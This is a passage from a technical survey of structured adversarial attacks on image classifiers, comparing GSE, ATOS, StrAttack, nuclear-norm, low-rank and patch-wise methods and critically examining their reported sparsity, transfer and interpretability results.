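Lengthening the first phase from 10 to 100 iterations cuts the number of clusters by almost three quarters, while changing 14% more pixels and leaving the ℓ2 size the same. This is good evidence that the falling weights draw the changes together. The default of 50 iterations does not seem ideal, since 100 iterations gives fewer changed pixels and fewer clusters. Sadiku and colleagues tuned by the number of changed pixels plus the number of clusters, and by that measure 50 is the worst of the ten lengths they tested.

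In batches of 100 images, GSE took 3.2 seconds per image for untargeted attacks on the ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 15.2 for StrAttack and 9.9 for the nuclear-norm attack. Its proximal step treats each value separately, which takes less computation than handling groups or matrices at every iteration.

Adversarial training removed most of GSE's advantage in sparsity. Sadiku and colleagues attacked 10,000 images on a ResNet-50 trained against perturbations with an ℓ2 size of up to 3. GSE succeeded on 98.5% of images and changed an average of 14,246 pixels, nearly nine times as many as on the ordinary ResNet-50. StrAttack succeeded on every image and changed an average of 16,163 pixels, but its perturbations had a slightly smaller ℓ2 size, 13.2 compared with GSE's 13.9.

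Sadiku and colleagues conclude that robust models struggle to defend against GSE. However, the average ℓ2 size of GSE's perturbations was more than four times the limit used in training, so the result shows little about whether the defence works within that limit.

### ATOS and the smoothed count

Heshmati and colleagues introduced ATOS, short for Attack Through Overlapping Sparsity, in October 2025. It replaces the count of active groups with the smooth function

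Σ_G ( 1 − exp( −‖δ_G‖₂² / (2σ²) ) ).

The groups come from a sliding mask like StrAttack's, but they overlap much more. Heshmati and colleagues use 4-by-4 windows with a stride of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 16-by-16 windows with a stride of 2 on ImageNet.

The parameter σ controls how closely the function resembles a count. A window whose changes have an ℓ2 size of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the sum when σ is 1, 0.39 when σ is 0.1, and almost exactly 1 when σ is 0.01. At large values of σ, the function behaves like a squared ℓ2 penalty and penalises many small changes only lightly. ATOS starts with a large σ and halves it in stages. On CIFAR-10, the recommended starting value is about 4.8, which nine halvings reduce to about 0.009. The attack therefore begins with a dense perturbation and gradually concentrates it.

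The overlap encourages changes to form groups. With 4-by-4 windows at every position, a single changed pixel away from the border lies in 16 windows. Sixteen scattered pixels can touch 256 windows, but a solid 4-by-4 block touches only 49. The gradient of the penalty with respect to one value δⱼ is

(δⱼ / σ²) · Σ exp( −‖δ_G‖₂² / (2σ²) ),

where the sum runs over the windows that contain the value. The exponential is close to 1 in a window with hardly any changes and close to zero in one that already contains strong changes. Suppose σ is 0.05 and a value has changed by 0.01. If the other changes in each of its windows have an ℓ2 size of 0.2, the pull towards zero is about 3,000 times weaker than it would be for an isolated change. GSE achieves a similar effect by explicitly lowering the weights near changed pixels, whereas in ATOS it follows from the penalty itself.

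Heshmati and colleagues prove that the penalty is convex when σ is large enough relative to the largest change. They also bound how quickly its gradient can vary, which gives a safe step size for the penalty. They claim that the attack therefore converges to a stationary point, where, to first order, small moves no longer lower the objective.

This guarantee has several limits. It assumes that the objective has a technical regularity property and that the iterates have a finite limit point. The bound on the step size does not cover the network's loss, and the theorem applies to a fixed objective, whereas ATOS changes σ between stages. A stationary point also may not fool the network. ATOS reaches its 100% success rate by giving the attack loss more weight and starting again after each failure.

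### How ATOS compares with GSE and StrAttack

Heshmati and colleagues compared ATOS with GSE on three networks, using 8-by-8 windows for the patch count. ATOS succeeded on every image and GSE on at least 98.4% in each setting.

| Network and goal | Pixels, GSE | Pixels, ATOS | Patches, GSE | Patches, ATOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 convolutional network, untargeted | 29 | 15 | 150 | 146 |
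| CIFAR-10 convolutional network, least likely class | 75 | 52 | 267 | 259 |
| ImageNet ResNet-152, untargeted | 558 | 666 | 1,392 | 998 |
| ImageNet ResNet-152, least likely class | 2,953 | 1,957 | 5,830 | 2,261 |
| ImageNet vision transformer, untargeted | 374 | 860 | 1,107 | 860 |
| ImageNet vision transformer, least likely class | 2,325 | 2,644 | 5,113 | 2,644 |

ATOS has the lower patch count in all six settings, though on CIFAR-10 the difference is only about 3%. It changes fewer pixels in three of the six. The patch counts for the vision transformer are probably wrong, because they are identical to the pixel counts, and a perturbation away from the image's border always touches more patches than it has pixels. A solid square of 860 pixels, for example, touches about 1,320 patches.

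The comparison also omits the size of the changes. This version of ATOS has no term that limits it, while GSE uses most of its iterations to reduce the ℓ2 size. ATOS may therefore need fewer pixels in some settings because it changes each one more.

A second version of ATOS adds a smooth approximation of the ℓ∞ norm, whose gradient acts mainly on the largest changes. In untargeted attacks, this raises the average number of pixels it needs to change from 15 to 101 on CIFAR-10 and from 666 to 1,342 on ResNet-152.

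The second version still compares well with StrAttack. Across the two ImageNet networks and both goals, StrAttack changed 4.6 to 6.9 times as many pixels, and its average peak change was higher each time. For example, its untargeted attacks on ResNet-152 changed 9,324 pixels with an average peak of 0.037, compared with 0.026 for ATOS. This is stronger evidence for ATOS than the comparison with GSE, because ATOS did better on both measures.

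In the same experiments, the grouped homotopy attack succeeded on only 63% of CIFAR-10 images when untargeted and 51% when the target was the least likely class. It had succeeded every time in tests by Sadiku and colleagues and in tests by Zhu and colleagues, who used a network of about the same accuracy. Heshmati and colleagues say they searched carefully for good settings for every method, but a gap this large suggests that the settings or the code still affected the ranking.

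## Low-rank and smooth perturbations

A perturbation can have a strict structure and still change almost every pixel. The changes to one colour channel form a matrix with an entry for each pixel. If this matrix has rank one, the change at row i and column j is the product uᵢvⱼ, where u has one number per row and v has one per column. Every row then repeats the pattern v, scaled by uᵢ. On a 224-by-224 image, the 448 numbers in u and v determine all 50,176 changes.

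An attacker can favour low-rank perturbations by limiting the perturbation's nuclear norm. Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020), in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, appear to have been the first to use this limit in an attack. Other attackers smooth the gradient or the perturbation so that neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts, mainly to improve transfer between models.

### Why the nuclear norm favours rank one

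Every matrix is a sum of rank-one patterns, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the profiles uᵢ and vᵢ have length 1 and the singular value σᵢ is the strength of each pattern. The nuclear norm is the sum of these strengths, and the ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of their squares. The ℓ2 size therefore never exceeds the nuclear norm, and the two are equal only when the matrix has rank at most one.

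The nuclear-norm ball of radius ρ contains all matrices whose nuclear norm is at most ρ. Its extreme points are the matrices that are not averages of others in the ball. A matrix of nuclear norm ρ with several non-zero singular values is a weighted average of the rank-one matrices ρuᵢvᵢᵀ, with weights σᵢ/ρ, so it is not extreme. A rank-one matrix of nuclear norm ρ also has ℓ2 norm ρ, the largest in the ball. Averaging two different matrices of ℓ2 norm at most ρ gives a matrix of ℓ2 norm below ρ, so the rank-one matrix is extreme.

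The nuclear norm does not measure how many pixels a perturbation changes or how similar the changes to neighbouring pixels are. In a 4-by-4 array, changing one pixel by 1, all sixteen by 0.25, or all sixteen by ±0.25 in a chequerboard gives a nuclear norm of 1. Changing the four diagonal pixels by 0.5 gives 2, although all four perturbations have an ℓ2 size of 1. Shuffling the rows also leaves the nuclear norm unchanged. If a nuclear-norm attack produces smooth patterns, the smoothness comes from the network's gradient.

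### The Frank–Wolfe step

Projected gradient ascent could enforce this limit, but each projection needs the full singular value decomposition of every channel. Kazemi and colleagues instead use the Frank–Wolfe method, which needs no projection and also underlies SAIF and Auto-Frank-Wolfe. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient G of the loss that the attack is trying to raise.
2. Find the matrix S in the ball with the largest first-order gain. This is ρu₁v₁ᵀ, where u₁ and v₁ are the singular vectors for the largest singular value of G.
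3. Replace δ with (1 − γ)δ + γS, where γ is between 0 and 1.

The second step needs only the leading pair of singular vectors, which an iterative method can find without computing the full decomposition. The third step adds one rank-one pattern, so a channel that starts from zero has rank at most t after t iterations.

Suppose G has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its singular values are 3 and 1, and with ρ = 1 the best S changes all four values by 0.5, for a first-order gain of 3. The best perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 1 and no limit on rank would gain 3.16, so the restriction to rank one reduces the gain by about 5%. With an ℓ1 limit of 1, the best perturbation would put the whole change into one value and gain only 2.

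The choice of optimiser affects the attack's success even on the same ball. Kazemi and colleagues report that an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has 2.8% accuracy after 20 Frank–Wolfe iterations at radius 1 and 24.2% after 20 iterations of projected gradient ascent, although the table does not give the radius for the latter. The Frank–Wolfe attack clips the image to the permitted pixel range only at the end.

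The nuclear-norm attack produces dense perturbations. *Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2022) reports that they changed an average of 1,022.5 of the 1,024 pixels on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. On ImageNet, however, the same paper states that ordinary dense attacks change 11 to 14 times as many pixels as the nuclear-norm attack at radius 1. At that radius, the perturbations for an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 had an average ℓ2 size of 0.69, which is only 0.45/255 per value when spread evenly, so rounding in the saved images may explain the difference.

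### The group version and the blurred look

Kazemi and colleagues confine the changes by dividing the image into blocks, which may follow a segmentation of its contents, and limiting the sum of the perturbation's nuclear norms over those blocks. Each Frank–Wolfe iteration adds a rank-one pattern to a single block. By weighting the blocks, the attacker can allow stronger changes in highly textured regions, where people are less likely to notice them.

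The printed rule for choosing the block seems to contain an error. It selects the block whose gradient has the largest nuclear norm, but the gain from a rank-one pattern depends only on the gradient's largest singular value. If one block's gradient has singular values 3 and 0 and another's has 2 and 2, the rule selects the second block and gains 2ρ instead of 3ρ. The appendix to the 2020 paper gives the correct dual norm, which would select the first block.

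Kazemi and colleagues describe the visual effect as blurring, although the attack adds a pattern and does not average neighbouring pixels. When the two profiles vary gradually, their product forms broad light and dark areas, which probably soften the image's contrast. On CIFAR-10 they had to raise the radius to between 5 and 30 to display the effect, although the example image was already misclassified at 3. They judged the changes invisible up to radius 1 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet.

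### Distortion on adversarially trained models

The main result in the 2022 paper concerns an ImageNet ResNet-50 that Kazemi and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks of up to 8/255. It classified 50.0% of clean images correctly. Both attacks ran for 100 iterations:

| Attack | Limit | Accuracy | Average ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-norm | radius 1 | 38.3% | 1.45 |
| Nuclear-norm | radius 3 | 16.8% | 3.82 |
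| Nuclear-norm | radius 5 | 6.6% | 5.80 |
| Projected gradient, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 42.1% | 2.97 |
| Projected gradient, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 34.5% | 5.90 |
| Projected gradient, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 18.9% | 11.69 |

The abstract summarises this as near-zero accuracy at half the ℓ2 distortion. At almost the same ℓ2 size (5.8 or 5.9), accuracy is 6.6% under the nuclear-norm attack and 34.5% under the projected gradient attack. A separate test on 1,000 images, with a different clean accuracy, gave similar results, with 11.0% accuracy under the nuclear-norm attack at an ℓ2 size of 5.31 and 30.7% under the projected gradient attack at 11.57.

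But an ℓ∞ attack has a large ℓ2 size relative to its effect on the score, because it also changes values that hardly affect the score. The model had also been trained against ℓ∞ attacks, not against perturbations with larger peaks. A fairer test compares the nuclear-norm attack with one that limits the ℓ2 size directly. Kazemi and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks, and a ResNet-18 trained against ℓ2 attacks. Clean accuracy was 90%. The last three columns show averages over successful attacks.

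| Attack | Limit | Accuracy | Changed pixels | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-norm | radius 1 | 32.6% | 1,022 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| Group nuclear-norm | radius 1 | 74.5% | 148 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Group nuclear-norm | radius 3 | 34.6% | 225 | 2.02 | 0.42 |
| Group nuclear-norm | radius 5 | 17.6% | 297 | 2.70 | 0.49 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ2 | 1.0 | 33.7% | 1,022 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 24.2% | 1,022 | 1.68 | 0.031 |

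The ℓ2 attack needs an ℓ2 size of 1.00 to bring accuracy down to about a third, while the nuclear-norm attack needs 1.64 and the group version 2.02, so low rank makes the perturbation larger here. The ImageNet result is good evidence that ℓ∞ training leaves a model open to other kinds of perturbation, but it does not show that low-rank patterns are unusually efficient.

The experiment also includes StrAttack, but its average largest change is given as 2.05, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. The StrAttack figures must therefore use another scale, so they are little help in judging which attack is better.

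Adversarial training with nuclear-norm attacks gives some protection. A CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained this way kept 28.2% accuracy at radius 1.5, compared with 11.5% for the ℓ2-trained network and 19.1% for an ℓ∞-trained one. Its clean accuracy was 79.6%, ten points below that of the ℓ2-trained network.

### Why a later test found 47.4% success

Kazemi and colleagues report that the plain nuclear-norm attack at radius 5 cut the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 0.2%. The attack that succeeded on only 47.4% of images in the GSE paper had the same nominal radius, and Sadiku and colleagues ran it for 200 iterations instead of 100, so too few iterations can't explain its lower success rate.

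The attacks differ because Sadiku and colleagues implemented the group version. For the same radius, the group-norm ball lies inside the plain nuclear-norm ball, since the blocks' nuclear norms add up to at least the nuclear norm of the whole. For example, a uniform change across an image divided into a 7-by-7 grid of blocks has seven times the norm under the group definition. On the CIFAR-10 network above, grouping at radius 1 raised the accuracy under attack from 32.6% to 74.5%.

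The radius may also mean different things in the two papers. On colour images, Kazemi and colleagues report ℓ2 sizes above the corresponding nuclear norms, such as 1.64 against 1.01, which is impossible if the nuclear norm is summed over all three channels. If the norm is instead averaged over channels and the radius applies to each channel separately, the ℓ2 size can reach √3 times the radius. On greyscale MNIST, the reported ℓ2 sizes are below the nuclear norms, as expected with a single channel.

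This reading also explains why accuracy fell below the guaranteed level in their test of a network with certified robustness. The certificate guaranteed 52.3% accuracy for perturbations with an ℓ2 size of up to 0.25, but the nuclear-norm attack at radius 0.25 lowered accuracy to 48.7%. The attack limited each channel separately, so its total ℓ2 size could reach 0.43, outside the guarantee.

The scale used by Sadiku and colleagues is also uncertain. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, their version succeeded on 35.1% of images, with perturbations that had an average ℓ2 size of 15.6. A radius of 5 limits the ℓ2 size to 5 if it applies to the whole image, or 8.7 if it applies to each channel, so that test must have used a different radius or different units.

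Perturbation size alone does not explain the group attack's failures on the ordinary network. Its successful perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 1.81, close to the 1.68 that Kazemi and colleagues report for the plain attack. GSE always succeeded, with smaller perturbations on average, although these need not be low-rank. The group attack probably missed many perturbations that would have worked. Following the printed rule for choosing blocks would make its steps weaker than necessary. The attack also needs an estimate of how quickly the loss gradient can change, and an estimate that is too high makes every step too short.

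The attack succeeded more often on some networks, with rates of 57.9% on a vision transformer, 85.8% on VGG19 and 94.6% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20. The 47.4% figure is best read as specific to one implementation and one radius setting.

### Fixing the rank directly

An attacker can also set the rank in advance. In *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024) write each channel of the perturbation as a product UV, where U has r columns and V has r rows, and run gradient ascent on U and V. After each step, the attack rescales the product to the chosen ℓ2 norm. When r is a tenth of the maximum rank, U and V together have about a fifth as many entries as the full perturbation.

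They tested perturbations of this rank on 5,000 images per dataset. At equal ℓ2 size, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 8.0% accuracy under the low-rank attack and 1.8% under ordinary projected gradient ascent. On eight adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, accuracy was 2 to 6 points higher under the low-rank attack than under the ordinary one. At half the maximum rank, the two attacks were equally effective on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

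When Savostianova and colleagues matched the attacks by nuclear norm instead, the low-rank version was much stronger, leaving one adversarially trained ImageNet network with 14.6% accuracy, compared with 30.4% for the full-rank attack. However, for a given nuclear norm, a perturbation with fewer singular values can have a larger ℓ2 size. If each perturbation's singular values are equal, a rank-22 pattern would have 3.2 times the ℓ2 size of a rank-224 pattern with the same nuclear norm. The low-rank attack's advantage also shrinks as the permitted rank rises, as expected if it came from this extra size.

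Savostianova and colleagues chose a low-rank attack because ordinary projected gradient perturbations mainly affect some of an image's singular values, which they take as a sign that the perturbations are approximately low-rank. Averages reported by Kazemi and colleagues suggest a weaker conclusion, that ordinary perturbations are more regular than noise but still far from rank one. A matrix of rank r has a nuclear norm of at most √r times its ℓ2 size. For an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on ImageNet, this implies a typical rank of at least 78 out of 224, if the reported nuclear norm is a channel average. The same calculation gives about 160 for random noise and 2.5 for the nuclear-norm attack at radius 5.

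Low rank may be more useful for limiting a search. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) restricts the random search directions of black-box attacks to a low-rank subspace, and reports that this makes the attacks more successful and more efficient. These attacks query the target model, so the result is not evidence about transfer between models. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) adapts the nuclear-norm and fixed-rank attacks to find a single perturbation that works across many video frames.

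### From low rank to smoothness

A smooth perturbation is usually close to low-rank, but a low-rank perturbation need not be smooth. A chequerboard, for example, has low rank but changes abruptly from one square to the next. For low-frequency attacks, the discrete cosine transform gives an exact limit on the rank. It writes each channel as a weighted sum of patterns, each the product of a vertical and a horizontal wave. If an attack uses only the k lowest frequencies in each direction, each channel of the perturbation is a matrix of rank at most k.

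Low rank by itself does not seem to help transfer much. Kazemi and colleagues tested nuclear-norm perturbations of 4,000 ImageNet images on three convolutional networks. The perturbations fooled their source model at least 99.3% of the time, but the other two networks only 11.7% to 18.2% of the time. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that the perturbations depend mainly on the network. They did not include a dense attack for comparison, so their experiment cannot show whether low rank helped or hurt transfer. In targeted tests by Sadiku and colleagues, transfer success ranged from 5.3% to 20.0%.

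Methods that make neighbouring changes similar were designed to improve transfer. Zhou and colleagues (2018) added a term that favours perturbations that stay large after a small averaging filter. Neighbouring changes with opposite signs cancel under the filter, so the term encourages patches of changes with the same sign. The attack also pushes the network's internal features away from those of the clean image, so it is hard to attribute any gain in transfer to smoothness alone.

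Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) smoothed the gradient instead. Their translation-invariant attack optimises a perturbation to work on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Averaging the gradients from all the copies would take many backward passes, but if the network responds almost identically to shifted images, blurring a single gradient gives nearly the same result. For example, if five neighbouring values have gradients (3, −1, 2, −1, 3), a gradient-sign attack moves them up, down, up, down and up. Blurring with weights (¼, ½, ¼), and zeros beyond the ends, gives (1.25, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1.25), so all five move up. The strongest version fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average, but it combined blurring with several source models and other techniques.

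*Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) examines the idea behind this method by measuring how often a perturbation still fools its source model after a small shift relative to the image. Ordinary perturbations often stop working when shifted, and attacks whose perturbations keep working more often also tend to transfer better. A smooth pattern changes little when shifted by a pixel, which may be one reason smoothing helps transfer.

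Low-frequency attacks also search a smaller space, and this alone might explain their success. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested this by removing different bands of frequencies from the perturbation. Transfer improved only when the low frequencies remained, so a smaller search space was not enough. Adversarially trained models were roughly as vulnerable to these low-frequency attacks as undefended ones. However, people could see the perturbations with changes of up to 16/255.

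Li and colleagues (2019) found that attacks on defended models tend to produce regionally homogeneous perturbations, which change whole regions of an image in similar ways. They trained a small module to turn ordinary gradients into such patterns, and reported an average gain of 14 percentage points over earlier attacks on nine defences. The module tended to produce almost the same perturbation for every image.

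### Patch-wise attacks and their retest

The patch-wise attack by Gao and colleagues (2020) takes larger steps than usual, so the accumulated change at many pixels soon exceeds the limit ε. It spreads this excess, which an ordinary attack would discard, over the surrounding pixels with a filter W and moves each pixel by a fixed amount γ in the resulting direction. It then clips the image as usual.

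Suppose three neighbouring values have changed by (16, −16, 16), in units of 1/255, and the limit is 16. If the next step adds 16 to each, the total changes are (32, 0, 32), and the outer two exceed the limit by 16. A filter that averages each value's two neighbours moves this excess to the middle. With γ also equal to 16, all three changes are 16 after clipping, whereas an ordinary attack would leave the middle one at 0.

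Gao and colleagues reported average gains of 9.2 percentage points on defended models and 3.7 on ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues retested the attack in their 2026 benchmark, using the common settings described earlier and a ResNet-50 as the source. The table gives success rates on some of the unseen models, and its last column averages all 12 unseen models and defences. The published averages also include the source. DiffPure is a defence that adds noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model.

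| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained | DiffPure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient-sign | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% | 8.7% | 21.7% |
| With momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 13.3% | 33.1% |
| Patch-wise | 74.9% | 57.9% | 16.3% | 20.6% | 42.1% | 38.3% | 40.2% |
| Variance tuning | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% | 41.9% | 22.9% | 48.8% |
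| Enhanced momentum | 84.7% | 64.3% | 25.2% | 53.1% | 43.6% | 19.1% | 50.9% |

The patch-wise attack nearly doubles the average of the plain gradient-sign attack and beats it on every unseen model. Some of this gain may come from the larger steps, since the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the spreading. Adding momentum, which combines the current gradient with earlier ones, gives better transfer than the patch-wise attack on three of the four transformers.

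Variance tuning and enhanced momentum do better on average than the patch-wise attack, although they don't make neighbouring pixels change alike. They combine gradients from several slightly altered versions of the image, whereas the patch-wise attack combines changes from neighbouring pixels. Their lead is largest on transformers such as Swin. The patch-wise attack does better than both against two defences that add noise, DiffPure and randomised smoothing, with 35.0% against 30.5% and 30.3% on the latter. Noise probably disrupts fine patterns more than broad ones, which would favour an attack that changes whole patches.

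## Where grouped perturbations fall in the image

Xu and colleagues claim that StrAttack's changes match the regions that decide an image's class more closely than the changes made by earlier attacks. Sadiku and colleagues go further and say that group-sparse attacks change semantically meaningful pixels, in a way that people can interpret. If that is right, these attacks might transfer better, because networks trained on similar photographs may rely on the same parts of an object. An attack on those parts could then fool models the attacker never used.

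A grouped perturbation can lie on the object, on pixels that the attacked model relies on, or on pixels that most models rely on. These regions can differ. For example, a network may recognise a boat partly by the water around it. The argument about transfer depends on the perturbation lying on pixels that most models use, but nearly all published measurements cover only the attacked model.

### Two maps and a score

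The adversarial saliency map comes from Papernot and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel attack. Xu and colleagues use a simplified version that considers only two logits, Z₀ for the true label and Z_t for the target. For each colour value i,

ASMᵢ = (∂Z_t/∂xᵢ) · |∂Z₀/∂xᵢ|

if raising xᵢ increases the target's logit and decreases the true label's, and zero otherwise. The map therefore ignores every value that the attacker would do better to lower. If the signs of the two gradients were unrelated, about three quarters of the map would be zero.

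The class activation map needs no pixel gradients. It applies to networks that average the outputs of their last convolutional layer over all positions before computing the logits. If channel k has activation f_k(i, j) at position (i, j), and class c gives that channel the weight w_k, the map at that position is

CAM_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_k · f_k(i, j).

Averaging the map over all positions gives the logit for class c, apart from a constant. The map thus divides the class's score among parts of the image, but only coarsely. In Inception-v3, it has 8 by 8 positions, which must be enlarged to cover 299 by 299 pixels.

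To compare a perturbation with either map, Xu and colleagues set a mask B to 1 wherever the map exceeds a threshold and to 0 elsewhere. The interpretability score is

IS(δ) = ‖B ⊙ δ‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂.

A score of 1 means the whole perturbation lies on salient values. The squares of the shares of ℓ2 size inside and outside the mask add up to 1, rather than the shares themselves, so a perturbation that scores 0.77 still has 64% of its ℓ2 size outside the mask.

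The eight-value example from earlier, with gradients (3, 1 | 2, 2.5 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5), shows how the score behaves. Suppose half of each gradient comes from the target's logit rising and half from the true label's falling. The saliency map is then a quarter of each gradient squared, and its three highest entries are the first, third and fourth. With those three as the mask, the scores are:

| Penalty | ℓ2 size on salient values | Total ℓ2 size | Score |
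|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.90 | 1.48 | 0.61 |
| ℓ2 | 1.16 | 1.26 | 0.92 |
| Squared ℓ2 plus group lasso | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.98 |
| Group lasso | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.00 |
| ℓ1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The sparser perturbations score higher, although the eight numbers don't depict anything. These perturbations concentrate on the values with the largest gradients, which are also the values marked as salient on the map.

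### Scores for StrAttack, GSE and ATOS

Xu and colleagues report average scores of 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, using activation maps on 500 ImageNet examples. These scores correspond to roughly 59% and 42% of the perturbation's squared size. StrAttack also scores higher with adversarial saliency maps, at thresholds from the 30th to the 90th percentile. They concede that this gain does not look significant, but note that StrAttack achieves it while changing far fewer pixels.

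These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what an attack would score by chance. Xu and colleagues don't give the threshold behind the 0.77, but a follow-up, *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019), uses the top 30% of each map. With that mask, a perturbation spread evenly over the image scores √0.3, or 0.55. A single small cluster in a random place would usually score 1 or 0, with an average of about 0.3. If the original experiment used a similar threshold, the Carlini–Wagner attack scores only modestly above an even spread, while StrAttack scores well above both baselines. StrAttack's changes therefore probably favour regions that the attacked network uses.

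The follow-up compares four attacks on 5,000 ImageNet examples, using activation maps and two other kinds of map. One of these, RISE, hides random parts of the image and records how the class score changes. StrAttack agreed most with the maps and the iterative gradient-sign attack least. The latter's low score is unsurprising because it changes almost every value by a similar amount. Half of the comparison used maps of the attacked image for the target class. The perturbation helped produce those maps, so some agreement with them is inevitable.

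Xu and colleagues also removed the perturbation from one 13-by-13 block at a time and measured how far the true label's logit recovered and the target label's fell. Blocks with larger perturbations tended to have larger effects, and this correlation was strongest for StrAttack. StrAttack's correlation is probably higher partly because it leaves most blocks unchanged, and removing the perturbation from an unchanged block can have no effect.

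Sadiku and colleagues computed scores from adversarial saliency maps for targeted attacks on three networks, with thresholds from the 50th to the 90th percentile. GSE scored higher than StrAttack and the nuclear-norm attack, especially at high percentiles, where the mask contains only the most salient values. All three group attacks scored higher than the pixel-count attacks PGD0 and Sparse-RS. A perturbation spread evenly over the image would score at most 0.71 at the 50th percentile and 0.32 at the 90th, so we can infer little about the attacks from the downward slope of such curves.

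Heshmati and colleagues report that the version of ATOS that limits the largest change scores higher than StrAttack on every network they compared. This version scores about the same as the grouped homotopy attack.

### Why some overlap is inevitable

The score compares the perturbation with the adversarial saliency map, and both come from the same gradients. At the start of a targeted attack, if the true label has the highest logit, the gradient of the Carlini–Wagner loss is proportional to the gradient of that logit minus the gradient of the target's. The adversarial saliency map multiplies these two gradients. StrAttack's penalty restricts the changes to blocks where the loss gradient is large. A high score therefore mainly shows that the attack followed the gradient, which it would do even if the network relied on patterns that mean nothing to people.

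The objection is weaker for activation maps, which measure how the network's last layer divides up the class score. However, the attack has to lower that same score, which it can often do most easily where the map is high. Some overlap is therefore expected here too, so the 0.77 is evidence about the attacked network and not about recognisable features.

Sadiku and colleagues attribute the gap between the group attacks and the pixel-count attacks to grouping, but the attacks also differ in how they distribute the change within a pixel. In the eight-value example, suppose an attack changes only group 1, where just the first value is salient. Changes proportional to the gradients (3, 1), which an ℓ2 penalty favours, score 0.95. Equal changes to both values, which are closer to the saturated colours of a pixel-count attack, score 0.71. Attacks that change the same pixels can therefore have considerably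 different scores. Sparse-RS is at a further disadvantage because its random search does not use gradients.

Saliency maps are also unstable. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues in which imperceptible changes to an image made its saliency map highlight quite different features without changing the predicted label. A pixel's prominence on a gradient map is therefore weak evidence that the network's decision depends on that pixel.

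### Controls that would separate the explanations

One useful control would be to move each perturbation's changed blocks to random positions, keeping their number and strength, and recompute the score. This would give a chance level for that perturbation. It would not account for overlap that arises because objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the centre, which may lead both the changes and the maps to favour the centre. Scoring each perturbation against the map of a different image would help correct for this.

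A researcher could test whether the regions matter to other models by scoring the same perturbation on the map of a network that the attack never used. The StrAttack, GSE and ATOS papers and the 2019 follow-up report neither this control nor the one with random blocks. The follow-up varies how the map is made, but every map comes from the attacked network.

Imtiaz and colleagues tested whether SAIF's changes lie on the object, using ImageNet's hand-drawn bounding boxes because they considered activation maps unreliable. They divided the number of changed pixels inside the box by the sum of the box's area and the number of changed pixels outside it. SAIF scored 0.126 in untargeted attacks and 0.118 in targeted ones, compared with 0.006 for SparseFool and 0.001 for GreedyFool. They did not include StrAttack or GSE in the test.

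This measure depends heavily on how many pixels an attack changes. If 200 changed pixels all lie inside a box that covers half of a 299-by-299 image, the score is 0.004. To reach 0.126 with 200 pixels, the box can cover at most 1.8% of the image. The paper's table lists the limit as 200 values, but the text gives 2,000, which would allow a box of up to 18%. SAIF's mask can also exceed its nominal limit, which would raise the score. A clearer measure would compare the share of changed pixels inside the box with the box's share of the image.

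*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) compared a network's saliency maps with records of where people looked in photographs of birds. The overlap was about 33% for the top 5% of pixels and 42% for the top 10%. Both figures are well above the 5% and 10% expected by chance, but most of the pixels the network was most sensitive to were still not the ones people looked at most.

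### Changes as counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation shows how an image would have to differ for a model to choose another class. Heshmati and colleagues claim that ATOS produces such explanations by replacing important regions of the original object with features of the new class. This claim requires more than a high interpretability score, because the changed regions have to look meaningful as well as be in the right place.

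They make the claim only for robust networks. They say that on an ordinary vision transformer, the changes lie only partly on the object and reflect how the model processes the image more than anything meaningful to people. Their evidence is two ImageNet photographs attacked on two networks that rank highly for robustness. They judged ATOS's changes more meaningful than those of the other attacks. They found that StrAttack's changes were not always meaningful, GSE's were better but sometimes failed to fool the network, and the nuclear-norm attack's looked like noise. They report no ratings by independent viewers.

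The networks' training may explain much of this effect. Because the ℓ1 norm is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm, training against small ℓ∞ attacks in effect penalises the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses this to explain why adversarially trained networks have sparse saliency maps. Earlier experiments had also found these maps to be closer to human perception. An attack that follows the gradients of such a network will tend to make more recognisable changes whatever its penalty. Boreiko and colleagues, for example, obtained understandable changes from an adversarially trained classifier with an ℓ1.5 limit and no groups. Heshmati and colleagues compared all the attacks on the same networks, so grouping may still help, but two photographs are too few to establish this.

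### From one network to others

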